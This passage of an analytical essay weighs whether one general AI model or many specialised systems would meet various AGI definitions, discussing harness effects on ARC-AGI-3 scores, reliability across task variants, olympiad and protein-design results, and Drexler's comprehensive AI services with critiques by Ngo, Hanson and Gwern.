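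The Navier-Stokes proof is good evidence for a claim about OpenAI's whole set of models, which is roughly the claim Brockman made, but weaker evidence for a claim about Astra. Both models' work would count under the Marcus-Brundage bet, which is worded in the plural, but not under Marcus's prediction, which is about a single system. It seems plausible that the internal model could have formalised its own proof and so done both jobs, but the way OpenAI divided the work is no evidence that it could.

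### One model, two scores

The score that attracted the most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

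| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The whole table is more informative than the usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9%, which are the best scores in each harness but come from different effort settings. With the adapter, Astra scored almost perfectly at every setting. Without it, Astra was more than 30 points behind even at maximum effort, which suggests that it mostly lacked memory rather than reasoning ability.

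OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to the model.

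OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% simply as Astra's score. The opposite claim, in The Next Web's headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It gives Astra back its own earlier reasoning, and the people who set the human baseline could also remember their reasoning between moves. It seems fair to credit the 99.9% to one agent made up of Astra and an ordinary memory, but not to the model alone.

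There are still reasons to care about the lower score. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which provides all the information a player needs. Its staff also can't read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves, so they can't check exactly what the model carries from move to move. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert interviewed in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026), raised the general problem. If AGI means being smarter than humans, she asked, "using what tools, memory, or other forms of scaffolding?"

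Some harnesses make an even bigger difference. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, report that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% in their harness and 30.16% without it. A weaker model can evidently match Astra's best score with enough help, so a score near 100% doesn't show which model is more capable.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting patrols. ARC Prize reasonably treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, but it matters who made the tools. The maze program would have been outside help if an engineer had written it. Because Astra wrote it during the game, Astra in effect made its own eleventh specialist, which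 the plain switchboard couldn't do.

ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI, because the games in the test have fixed rules and definite goals, which most situations in life lack.

### Every task, every time

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Two months later, researchers at Google published a test of roughly this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

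The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants that might change the names or the layout but need the same skill. Kelly and colleagues put every question to each model six times and calculated three kinds of score. The first is the chance of a right answer on a single try. The second is the chance of at least one right answer in 16 tries, four on each question in a family. The third and strictest is the chance that all 16 are right.

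A single wrong answer can lower the strict score sharply. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly all six times, but gets the fourth right only five times. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the fourth question, and only five exclude the wrong one. The family therefore scores 5/15, or one third, although the model got 23 of its 24 answers right.

| Model | One try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
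|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. The claim "GPT-6 Astra can do every kind of task in this exam" is true if one success per task family is enough. If "can do" means getting it right every time, Astra can do about five in six families. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

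These figures overstate how often models fail at ordinary tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong. The models also had no tools or harness, which makes the exam a good test of the model alone, but someone using Astra at work might give it software that catches some of these mistakes.

The results also don't show that Astra is less reliable than people. Human volunteers, also without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, which is lower than Astra's score. All four volunteers were right on only 86 of the 136 questions. No volunteer had 16 tries at a question, so the human score on the strict measure is unknown. If people don't achieve perfection, it isn't fair to require it under a definition based on human-level ability.

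For a claim about every task, the kinds of mistakes matter more than the average score. The models were best at mathematical and rule-following questions and worst at visual ones, while the reverse was true of people. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception. An AI can therefore beat people on average and still fail at things that nearly everyone can do. This is a serious problem for a definition like high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to be better than people at each task, but not for a definition that uses an average score.

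Adding more models might not fix this, since different models often fail on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least some of the time. A router could send that variant to one of the other three models, but it would have to identify the difficult question in advance.

Small error rates also add up over a long job. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and the errors are independent, a 20-step job succeeds only about 54% of the time, unless something catches the mistakes. Anyone who claims that one system can do every task should therefore specify how many attempts it gets and how often it has to succeed. For its most physical task, assembling the model Ferrari, the Metaculus question requires only one success, even if the system fails on later attempts.

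## Why might one general model replace specialised ones?

The general model with ten skills and the switchboard with ten specialists got the same scores, so a company would need other reasons to prefer one. People who expect general models to replace specialists usually give some mix of four reasons: what a model learns on one job can help it with others, its maker pays for training only once, no information is lost between components, and methods that use more computation have a long record of beating hand-built ones. All four are plausible, but none shows that a general model will beat a good specialist at the specialist's own job.

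### Skills that carry over

Training a model on one task can improve its performance on another, because both tasks use the same weights. This is called transfer. A model that has learned from contracts how "unless" changes the meaning of a sentence doesn't have to learn it again for medical instructions. Specialised models for contracts and medicine would each have to learn it, from less text. Transfer should therefore help most with tasks that have few examples.

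Transfer, where training on one task improves performance on another, is easy to demonstrate between closely related tasks. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, trained a small version of Nvidia's Nemotron model on problems from many programming contests. Its single-try score rose from 21.7% to 48.5% on one international contest, from 16.9% to 51.0% on another, and from 17.6% to 71.6% on a third test, although the training data excluded the test problems. But all three tests are about programming, so a model specialised in programming would benefit from this transfer too. Transfer favours one general model over specialised ones only if it also occurs between distant subjects.

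DeepMind's Gato (2022), an early attempt to combine distant subjects, was a single network with about 1.2 billion weights that learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. It got at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. However, Gato learned its games by imitating recordings of specialist agents that DeepMind had each trained on one task, and those specialists still played Atari better than Gato did. Gato showed that one network can learn hundreds of unrelated skills, but it is weak evidence that the skills improve one another enough to make specialists unnecessary.

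### Paying for training once

The cost argument is simple arithmetic. For any model:

total cost = cost of training + number of requests × cost per request

Suppose a general model costs $100 million to train and a specialist costs $5 million. Twenty specialists cost as much as the general model, so a company with 200 different jobs would spend less by training the general one. This cost advantage can also give market power to whoever has the $100 million.

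The cost per request can reverse the result. Suppose the general model costs 2 cents per request and the specialist 0.1 cents. A company that already has the general model would recover the $5 million spent on a specialist after about 260 million requests. The specialist is therefore the better choice for a job that comes up billions of times a year, but not for the many jobs that come up occasionally.

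These prices are made up, but specialists are often much smaller. *A multimodal foundation model for controllable protein generation and representation learning* describes PoET-2, a protein specialist with only 182 million weights. Its developer claims it beats protein models that are orders of magnitude larger.

A better version of a general model can also improve all ten jobs at once, whereas the owner of ten specialised models has to rebuild each one.

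### Losses between components

A chain of specialists has to pass on its work in a form that the next component accepts, and anything that doesn't fit is lost. For example, Google DeepMind's geometry system AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine, which derives new facts from known ones by fixed rules. The system needs each problem written in its own formal language.

According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, the formal language AlphaGeometry used to state problems originally covered 66% of the geometry problems set at International Mathematical Olympiads from 2000 to 2024, and the researchers extended it to cover 88%. AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of the problems, which was nearly all of those the extended language could express. About three-quarters of its failures were problems the language could not express.

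A model that reads ordinary English doesn't have this limitation. *AMix-2* (2026) applies the same idea to proteins by putting words and protein sequences into a shared vocabulary, so a single model can reason about a protein in English and then write a new sequence.

Handing work to a specialised system also has benefits. AlphaProof, a companion system to AlphaGeometry 2, wrote its proofs in a formal language, so a computer could check every step. A model that writes its proofs in English needs some other way to find its mistakes.

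### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. During a single project, a researcher's computing budget is roughly fixed, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge, such as rules about what makes a good chess position. This helps at first but then stops helping, while search and learning, the two methods Sutton favours, keep improving as more computation becomes available.

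Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Deep Blue relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" supports general methods, although people often cite it in favour of one big model. Several of the winning programs, including Deep Blue, were specialists, so Xu's distinction between a general algorithm and a general system applies here. Ten specialists that each learn from huge amounts of data fit the essay's argument as well as one general model does. OpenAI trained a specialist protein model, GPT-4b micro, and found that larger models and datasets gave predictable gains, much as they do for ordinary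 language models.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" suggests that a specialised model's lead should shrink as computation gets cheaper if that lead comes from something people built into the model by hand. It gives little reason to expect the lead to disappear if the model is ahead because it has data that general models lack or costs less to run.

### Olympiad mathematics

In 2024, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* presented AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 as a combined system for the Olympiad, a contest for school students. Together they solved four of the six problems. McKay's *Google DeepMind's AI Scores Silver at International Math Olympiad* gives their score as 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Nover points out that the systems had unlimited time, while the students had four and a half hours per test.

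A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, reaching the gold-medal standard. The South China Morning Post reports that both were general-purpose reasoning models working in natural language. The Olympiad certified Google's result, but OpenAI did not enter and tested its model on the same problems itself, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

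This is good evidence that general models overtook the specialists, but the comparison isn't exact, because the problems were different and the general models benefited from another year of progress. DeepMind had also given the successful version of Gemini a collection of worked solutions, some hints about Olympiad problems and extra training on proofs, so it wasn't quite an everyday chatbot.

General models, or at least language models, have kept improving. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced full marks at the 2026 Olympiad. We can't tell from the scores how much either company tuned its model for the contest.

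### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a closer comparison, in which a specialist model and a general one attempted the same six problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

OpenAI made the specialist, o1-ioi, by training the general model o1 further on programming and adding a hand-designed strategy. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs. It grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted the most promising programs until it had used the 50 attempts contestants get per problem.

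The general model, o3, had much less help. It received each problem whole and wrote about 1,000 solutions. OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. The table also gives ratings from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 points, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | – |
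| o1-ioi with its full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The gold threshold was about 360 points, so o3 passed it and o1-ioi fell far short. Of the specialist's rating advantage over o1, 134 points came from extra training and 407, about three-quarters, came from the hand-built strategy. The general model o3 learned some of the same techniques on its own. On hard problems, it often wrote a slow but simple program first and used it to check the answers of a faster one.

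This fits the bitter lesson very well, although o3 had much more training and attempted the problems after the contest. A version of o3 with its own elaborate strategy might have scored higher still, but there wasn't one.

A recent result suggests that a general model might have replaced specialised ones in programming contests. Ficek and colleagues tuned the largest Nemotron model for contests and ran it during the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it.

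The system used a strategy called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, it generates up to 200 programs, submits ten that differ from one another, and uses the scores to write better ones. On the previous year's problems, the large model scored about 273 points before contest training, 304 after it, and 502 with GenCorrect. Most of the improvement again came from a strategy that people had designed.

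In a sense, o3's victory over the specialist was temporary, because people can build a new strategy around each new model. But the specialised weights seem to matter less than the headline score suggests. On a single try at the 2025 problems, GLM 5.2, a model without this contest training, got 66.0% of the points, while the large contest-trained Nemotron got 50.7%. A stronger general model with the same strategy would probably do at least as well.

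### A specialist with its own data

The financial company Bloomberg had a different advantage, its data. In 2023 it introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights. About half of its training text was financial, much of it from Bloomberg's own archive.

GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, came out the same month. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with BloombergGPT in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at the simpler job of picking out the names of people and organisations.

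Private data therefore wasn't enough for BloombergGPT to match GPT-4 on the task that needed the most reasoning. But GPT-4 was probably much larger, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of being general from the benefit of being big. General models are often also larger, since a company can justify a larger training budget for a model it can sell to everyone.

### Designing proteins

Protein design should be harder for a general model, because much of the knowledge is about three-dimensional shapes rather than text. A common task is to design a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen target. Designers choose a shape, then find a sequence of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that should fold into it. They filter the candidates by computer and make the best ones in a laboratory. Specialised models have done most of this work. One of the best known, RFdiffusion, generates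 the shapes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reported in November that the company's general models can design both protein shapes and sequences using reasoning and code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), describes how a model designed a protein to bind IL-7Rα, one of the targets. The model first proposed how the two proteins might touch, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that contact. Users can also specify features in ordinary language, such as the number of helices.

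In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small binders for five targets. The protein company Onava tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Every target had at least one success, but the Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 for one target and only one for another.

GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates went to the laboratory. The 10.9% therefore measures the combined performance of a general model and several specialised ones.

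A second experiment tested redesigned sequences. For the parts of small antibodies that touch the target, 128 of 182 new versions still bound, as did 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of antibodies used as drugs. These success rates are much higher, but altering a protein that already binds is easier than inventing one. Even so, for one target, the median new sequence differed from the original by 50%.

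| Test | OpenAI's general models | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed part | 43.7% (internal research model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| New binders that stuck in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, helped by specialists) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in 2023) |

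The first three rows are computer tests, and oaoage notes that memorised examples may have affected some of the benchmarks. On the first test, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, but the internal model did not.

The apparent clear defeat in the last row isn't based on a direct comparison. RFdiffusion's 19% comes from its original paper, which used a partly different set of targets. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that the success rate depends heavily on how strictly researchers filter candidates beforehand and on what they count as binding. That is true, but it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 would win a fair test. A fair test would run both models in the same pipeline on the same targets, with everything else unchanged.

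凤凰网 also argues that OpenAI's claim to need no specialised models is true only for the first half of the process. This is a fair criticism of the first experiment, but the second supports OpenAI's claim better because GPT-6.2 proposed new sequences itself.

### Where specialists still lead

OpenAI acknowledges that specialised models remain better at predicting a protein's complete structure from its sequence. This task suits them unusually well. The input and output always have the same form, and scientists have already worked out many structures that a model can learn from. Very little of that knowledge exists as ordinary text, and describing the task in English doesn't help much.

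General models also have trouble with strict constraints. *Generalists vs. Specialists* tested language models on artificial puzzles that imitate the design of biological sequences under precise rules. The models struggled when researchers simply prompted them. A language model could match or beat the specialised solver only when researchers put it inside a specialised optimisation algorithm, which repeatedly proposes sequences and learns from their scores.

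In other cases the specialist's main advantage is cost. The small Nemotron that Ficek and colleagues trained for contests uses 3 billion weights for each piece of text it processes, while the large general version uses 55 billion. On a single try at the IOI 2025 problems, the specialist scored 48.5% and the general model 45.5%, though the general model was slightly ahead on the other two tests. A specialist can therefore perform about as well with roughly an eighteenth of the active weights, which should make it faster and much cheaper to run. The small Nemotron was still well behind the best general models in the comparison, so a user who cares only about accuracy would not choose it.

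Specialised systems do best when a job is narrow, stays the same for years, and either comes up very often or depends on data that looks nothing like text. They do worse when a job changes from one request to the next or when the hard part is working out what to do. Contest mathematics has narrow rules, but every problem needs a new idea, which may be why specialised systems lost their lead there so quickly.

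### Replacing specialists or directing them

General models have replaced some specialised systems in mathematics and programming. A company that wanted to solve Olympiad problems today would start with a strong general model rather than separate systems for geometry and algebra, then perhaps add contest training and a good search strategy.

Developers now make many specialised models from general ones. OpenAI made o1-ioi from o1. AlphaGeometry 2 used the architecture of Gemini, Google's general model. Ficek and colleagues trained their contest models on worked solutions written by another company's general model. General models have largely replaced specialised language models trained from scratch. Developers still specialise models as a last step, but a new general model can make that step obsolete within a year or so.

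In protein science, general models tend to direct specialised ones, and sometimes the two are joined more tightly. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* connects a language model to ESM3, a model trained on millions of protein sequences. The language model takes ESM3's internal representations of a protein as input and reasons about what the protein does, so it doesn't have to learn protein biology from scratch. A combination like this can be one product and one agent, but its abilities don't come from one general model, and it is compatible with the specialised services that Drexler describes.

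GPT-6's results on shapes and sequences suggest that general models will take over more of the process, and a later model could plausibly do the filtering too. Even then, using one model for everything might not make sense. Filtering can mean scoring huge numbers of candidates in the same way, and a general model that could do this well might still call a small specialist model because it costs less to run.

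## Could separate AI services cover every task instead?

The switchboard with ten specialists couldn't do an eleventh job because nobody had trained a specialist for it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes a way around this that doesn't involve a single all-purpose AI. He describes a growing pool of AI services, some of which build more services, and calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

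### Services that build services

A service takes a request, does a bounded task with limited time and resources, delivers a result and stops. Drexler's standard example is translating text. A bounded task can still require broad knowledge. A superb translation service would know a lot of history, psychology and chemistry, but would use it only to choose words.

AI research consists of tasks too, which gives Drexler his main argument:

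1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will automate and speed up those parts as well.

The first step is an assumption, but anyone who expects AGI already accepts something like it. When Drexler wrote, programs could search for better network designs and training rules, but researchers had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected people to keep doing that for some time. Even so, programs that test researchers' ideas faster help them build better AI tools, which speed up the next round of research.

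Drexler describes runaway progress without the older picture's single AI that rewrites itself until it far surpasses people. Researchers already improve one another's tools without belonging to a single mind, and he thinks automated research can work the same way.

When a customer requests a task that no existing service performs, one service interprets the request, others design, train and test a new system, and another monitors it in use. The new system then joins the pool. The pool never has a ready-made service for every conceivable task, but it can keep getting closer.

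Drexler also separates learning a job from doing it. A self-driving car company can collect experience from its whole fleet, train a better version of the software and send it to every car, so individual cars don't have to learn from their own trips. With a million cars, the company gathers experience a million times as fast as with one, and the training cost is split a million ways. People can't pool their driving practice like this, and Drexler thinks that is partly why we imagine an AGI as an individual that learns as it goes.

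### The same range, organised differently

Drexler says that the "C" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. If someone objects that an AGI agent could do something CAIS couldn't, he replies that they have either misunderstood the model or don't believe anyone could build it. The two differ only in how they are organised. With a seamless interface, CAIS could be one product, but it would contain many models, need not act as one agent, and could have many owners.

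This equivalence is partly a matter of definition. Drexler counts developing new services and coordinating them as services too, so no task falls outside the pool. CAIS clearly describes how general ability could be organised, but it is not evidence that a real pool of services would cover every task.

Drexler also argues that a single agent isn't worth building. An AGI agent that designed spacecraft and treated patients would need engineering skills, medical skills, a way to choose between them and a way to learn new ones. CAIS needs all of these too. Combining them in one agent doesn't remove any of the work, and Drexler writes that the rewards for "this compression of functionality are difficult to see". Customers want specific results, such as a spacecraft or a cure, and no single job requires every ability at once.

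Drexler thinks people overlook this possibility because they start by imagining a unified mind and then ask how to divide it, which makes a modular system look like extra work. Engineers usually start with separate components and combine them, as when they join a vision system and a planning system to make a self-driving car.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AGI agent would be simpler because it is a single system. It is less convincing against someone who expects a large network to organise itself internally during training. That network would still have all the functions, but engineers would not have had to design them or the connections between them.

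### Finding the right service

A million services are useless if requests don't reach the right one. Drexler suggests thinking of possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks are close together. Each service is a tile that covers the tasks it can do. Broad services are large tiles, and a gap between tiles is a task that nobody has built a service for.

Deep learning offers a way to make such a map. Networks already represent sentences, pictures and products as lists of numbers, called vectors, and training gives similar things similar vectors. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

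similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they are barely related.

Suppose a customer wants a German contract in English, and the three numbers stand for language, law and vision. The request might have the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). These values are made up:

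| Service | Vector | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| General translator | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Legal translator | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Face recogniser | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The request goes to the legal translator. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers, and training sets their values. The method also works on a large scale. Drexler notes that the online retailer Alibaba was already using it to recommend products, with billions of items and customers.

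If no existing service is close enough to the task, the request goes to a service that trains new ones. If that isn't enough, it goes to a slower and more expensive service that does AI research. Tasks that no existing service covers therefore take longer and cost more, whereas a system that only routed requests to existing services would fail at them.

### Designing an aircraft with services

Some jobs need several services at once. Drexler's example is engineering design, and his scheme applies easily to designing a short-runway cargo plane for a small airline.

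- A conversational service talks to the airline, looks at its sketches and turns its wishes into a rough description.
- Another service turns the description into formal specifications, such as payload, runway length and cost, and goes back to the airline when two of them conflict.
- A group of design services proposes aircraft, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. The scoring includes requirements that nobody thought to mention, such as not deafening the people who live near the runway.
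- A library keeps good partial designs, perhaps a wing or a landing gear, for later projects.
- Further services screen the best designs and compare them with competing ones. Once the plane is flying, its record helps developers improve the design services.

Human engineers already divide the work in roughly this way. Drexler expects the real services to be even narrower, since designing a microchip and designing an airframe take very different methods. None of the services has a goal beyond its own step, which is the basis of the safety claims people make for CAIS.

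He makes a similar argument about medical research. Developing even one diagnostic test takes many kinds of expertise, and he finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as one task for one generic system to learn.

The aircraft is hard to divide among separate services because its parts depend on one another. A heavier engine needs a stronger wing, which weighs more and therefore requires a more powerful engine. If the engine service and the wing service exchange only finished designs, they could go through many rounds and still settle on a mediocre plane.

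### Tasks that don't come apart

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought this kind of problem was common. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he agreed with Drexler that services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

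Ngo used the article he was writing as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and the impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how a service for understanding the ideas would pass this changing impression to a service for writing essays. He objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and what information it passes to the others, not to modules as such. End-to-end training, which adjusts a whole system at once from input to output, was already outperforming systems that people had divided up by hand.

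In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson quotes a similar objection from the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Shah expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but he thought a "monolithic AGI agent" would beat them at most tasks once someone could build one.

Drexler replies that end-to-end training works on one task at a time, while general ability covers many largely unrelated tasks. Knowing ancient Greek doesn't help much with orbital mechanics, so there is little to gain from linking the two directly. If two services need to work closely together, as with the wing and the engine, developers can train them together and let them exchange vectors instead of words.

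That probably solves the performance problem, but people can't read the vectors. The more closely developers join the services, the more the result resembles the opaque unified system that Drexler wanted to avoid.

In Shah's later account of the disagreement, structured systems do the hardest tasks at any given time. End-to-end systems take over those tasks as data, models and computing power grow, and people build new structured systems for even harder ones. Programming contests have since followed this pattern. The general model o3 outperformed a specialist system that used a hand-built strategy, and Nvidia's researchers then put a new hand-built strategy around a newer model.

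Ngo also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a thousand services all need language, memory and common sense, it would be more efficient to build these once and put them in a single entity. If that entity could also learn new jobs quickly, nobody would need a separate service to train a specialist for each one. Drexler answered that services can share a component without merging, since a service trained for one customer can do similar work for others. They agreed that services could share components, but disagreed about whether the shared part would remain one component among many or grow until it performed most of the tasks.

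Hanson mostly sided with Drexler and compared the question to a firm's choice between making something and buying it. Firms tend to make things in-house when the work needs tight coordination with their main decisions, or when a good contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. By this test, the wing and the engine belong in one service, but a separate service can handle the airline's bookkeeping.

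Hanson suspects that people who expect one AI to absorb every task are repeating Marx's mistake of expecting a monopolist to take over each industry. He notes that most scholars today don't think firms would become huge even without regulation. He also suspects that these people underestimate how much internal structure large software needs.

The comparison with firms is useful because it shifts the question from whether there should be one system or many to how much work one system can handle efficiently. But we can't infer the answer for AI from the history of firms. Companies become harder to manage as they grow, and it isn't clear that giving a model another job creates similar difficulties.

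### The pull towards agents

Another objection is that even if services came first, competition would turn them into agents. The essayist Gwern makes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* about "tool AI", which only gives people information and leaves them to act on it.

Part of the argument is that human involvement limits speed. If people account for a fraction h of the time a job takes, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/h times as fast. In Gwern's example, human overseers cause half of a trading program's delay, so improving the program can at most double the speed of trading.

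The problem gets worse as AI improves. Suppose a job takes nine hours of computing and one hour of human checking. If better AI cuts the nine hours to six minutes, the human hour becomes about 91% of the total, and people will question whether it is necessary. Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes, similarly worried that if people have to check each subtask, a cure for cancer could arrive hours or even months later than it would with an autonomous agent.

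Drexler accepts that the need for speed in missile defence and trading pushes people to hand control to AI. He thinks strategic decisions are different, because quality matters more than speed, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person several excellent options. Ngo doubts that this would last, because once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep a human in the job. Drexler is probably right about nuclear strategy. But many decisions are neither urgent nor important enough for anyone to want to check, and companies will be tempted to leave those to AI.

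Gwern also argues that being able to act makes an AI more intelligent, because it can choose which examples to learn from, how long to spend on a hard question and when to look something up. Similarly, a medical trial that adapts to its early results can often stop sooner than one with a fixed plan. An agent can also choose to only answer the question, so it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

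Gwern's argument is strong against AI that only gives advice, but CAIS also includes agents, which Drexler counts as one kind of service. An agent can do a bounded task, such as booking a flight, by deciding for itself where to search and stopping once it has booked. So Gwern's argument is a good reason to expect many services to be agents, but not to expect one agent to do everything.

Early readers of Drexler's report asked why someone couldn't create an AGI agent almost immediately by connecting a planning service to one that carries out plans, then giving the pair access to all the other services. Drexler has no decisive answer. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects people to build AGI agents eventually unless someone actively prevents it. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his more recent writing, lists when people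 might still want agents as one of the questions he leaves underexplored.

### What the report missed

*Reframing Superintelligence* came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. The most damaging criticism, made in hindsight, is that it barely discusses foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to many jobs. Many readers came away thinking that developers would train a new model for each task, so automation would spread slowly from the cheapest tasks to automate to the most expensive.

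Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate each job separately. Ten jobs then cost $10 trillion, and the economy automates them one by one. If instead a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each job, the first job still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. In that case, almost nothing is automated for a long time, and then services for nearly everything appear together. These services are also built on the same few models, so they may share faults.

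The criticism is a little unfair, because Drexler does mention adapting an existing service to a neighbouring task, and his translator needs very broad knowledge. But he also wrote that it would be surprising if one network design were best for playing Go, identifying faces and translating French. He found it hard to imagine what "single-system generalization" across the whole of human knowledge could mean, though within about four years anyone with an internet connection could try such a system.

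Drexler revisited the report after GPT-4 appeared. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single technology was translating, summarising, answering medical questions and writing code. He accepted that this seriously weakened his argument about compression, though he didn't think it was decisive. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. But he still saw no persuasive reason to prefer one powerful agent to an organisation of task-focused ones.

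Drexler's revised view is that generality makes specialisation easier. With a different prompt or some extra training, the same model can be a translator in one place and a code reviewer in another. He summed this up in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, in 2025 by saying that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

The revision keeps CAIS viable but makes it harder to test, because it treats a service, once a kind of system, as closer to a kind of job. If a general model counts as a service whenever somebody gives it a bounded task, almost any AI product confirms the theory. Ngo had complained in 2019 that the idea of a service was fuzzy, noting that we could call every lobe of the human brain a service unless each service has a specific, known task.

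### The predictions in late 2026

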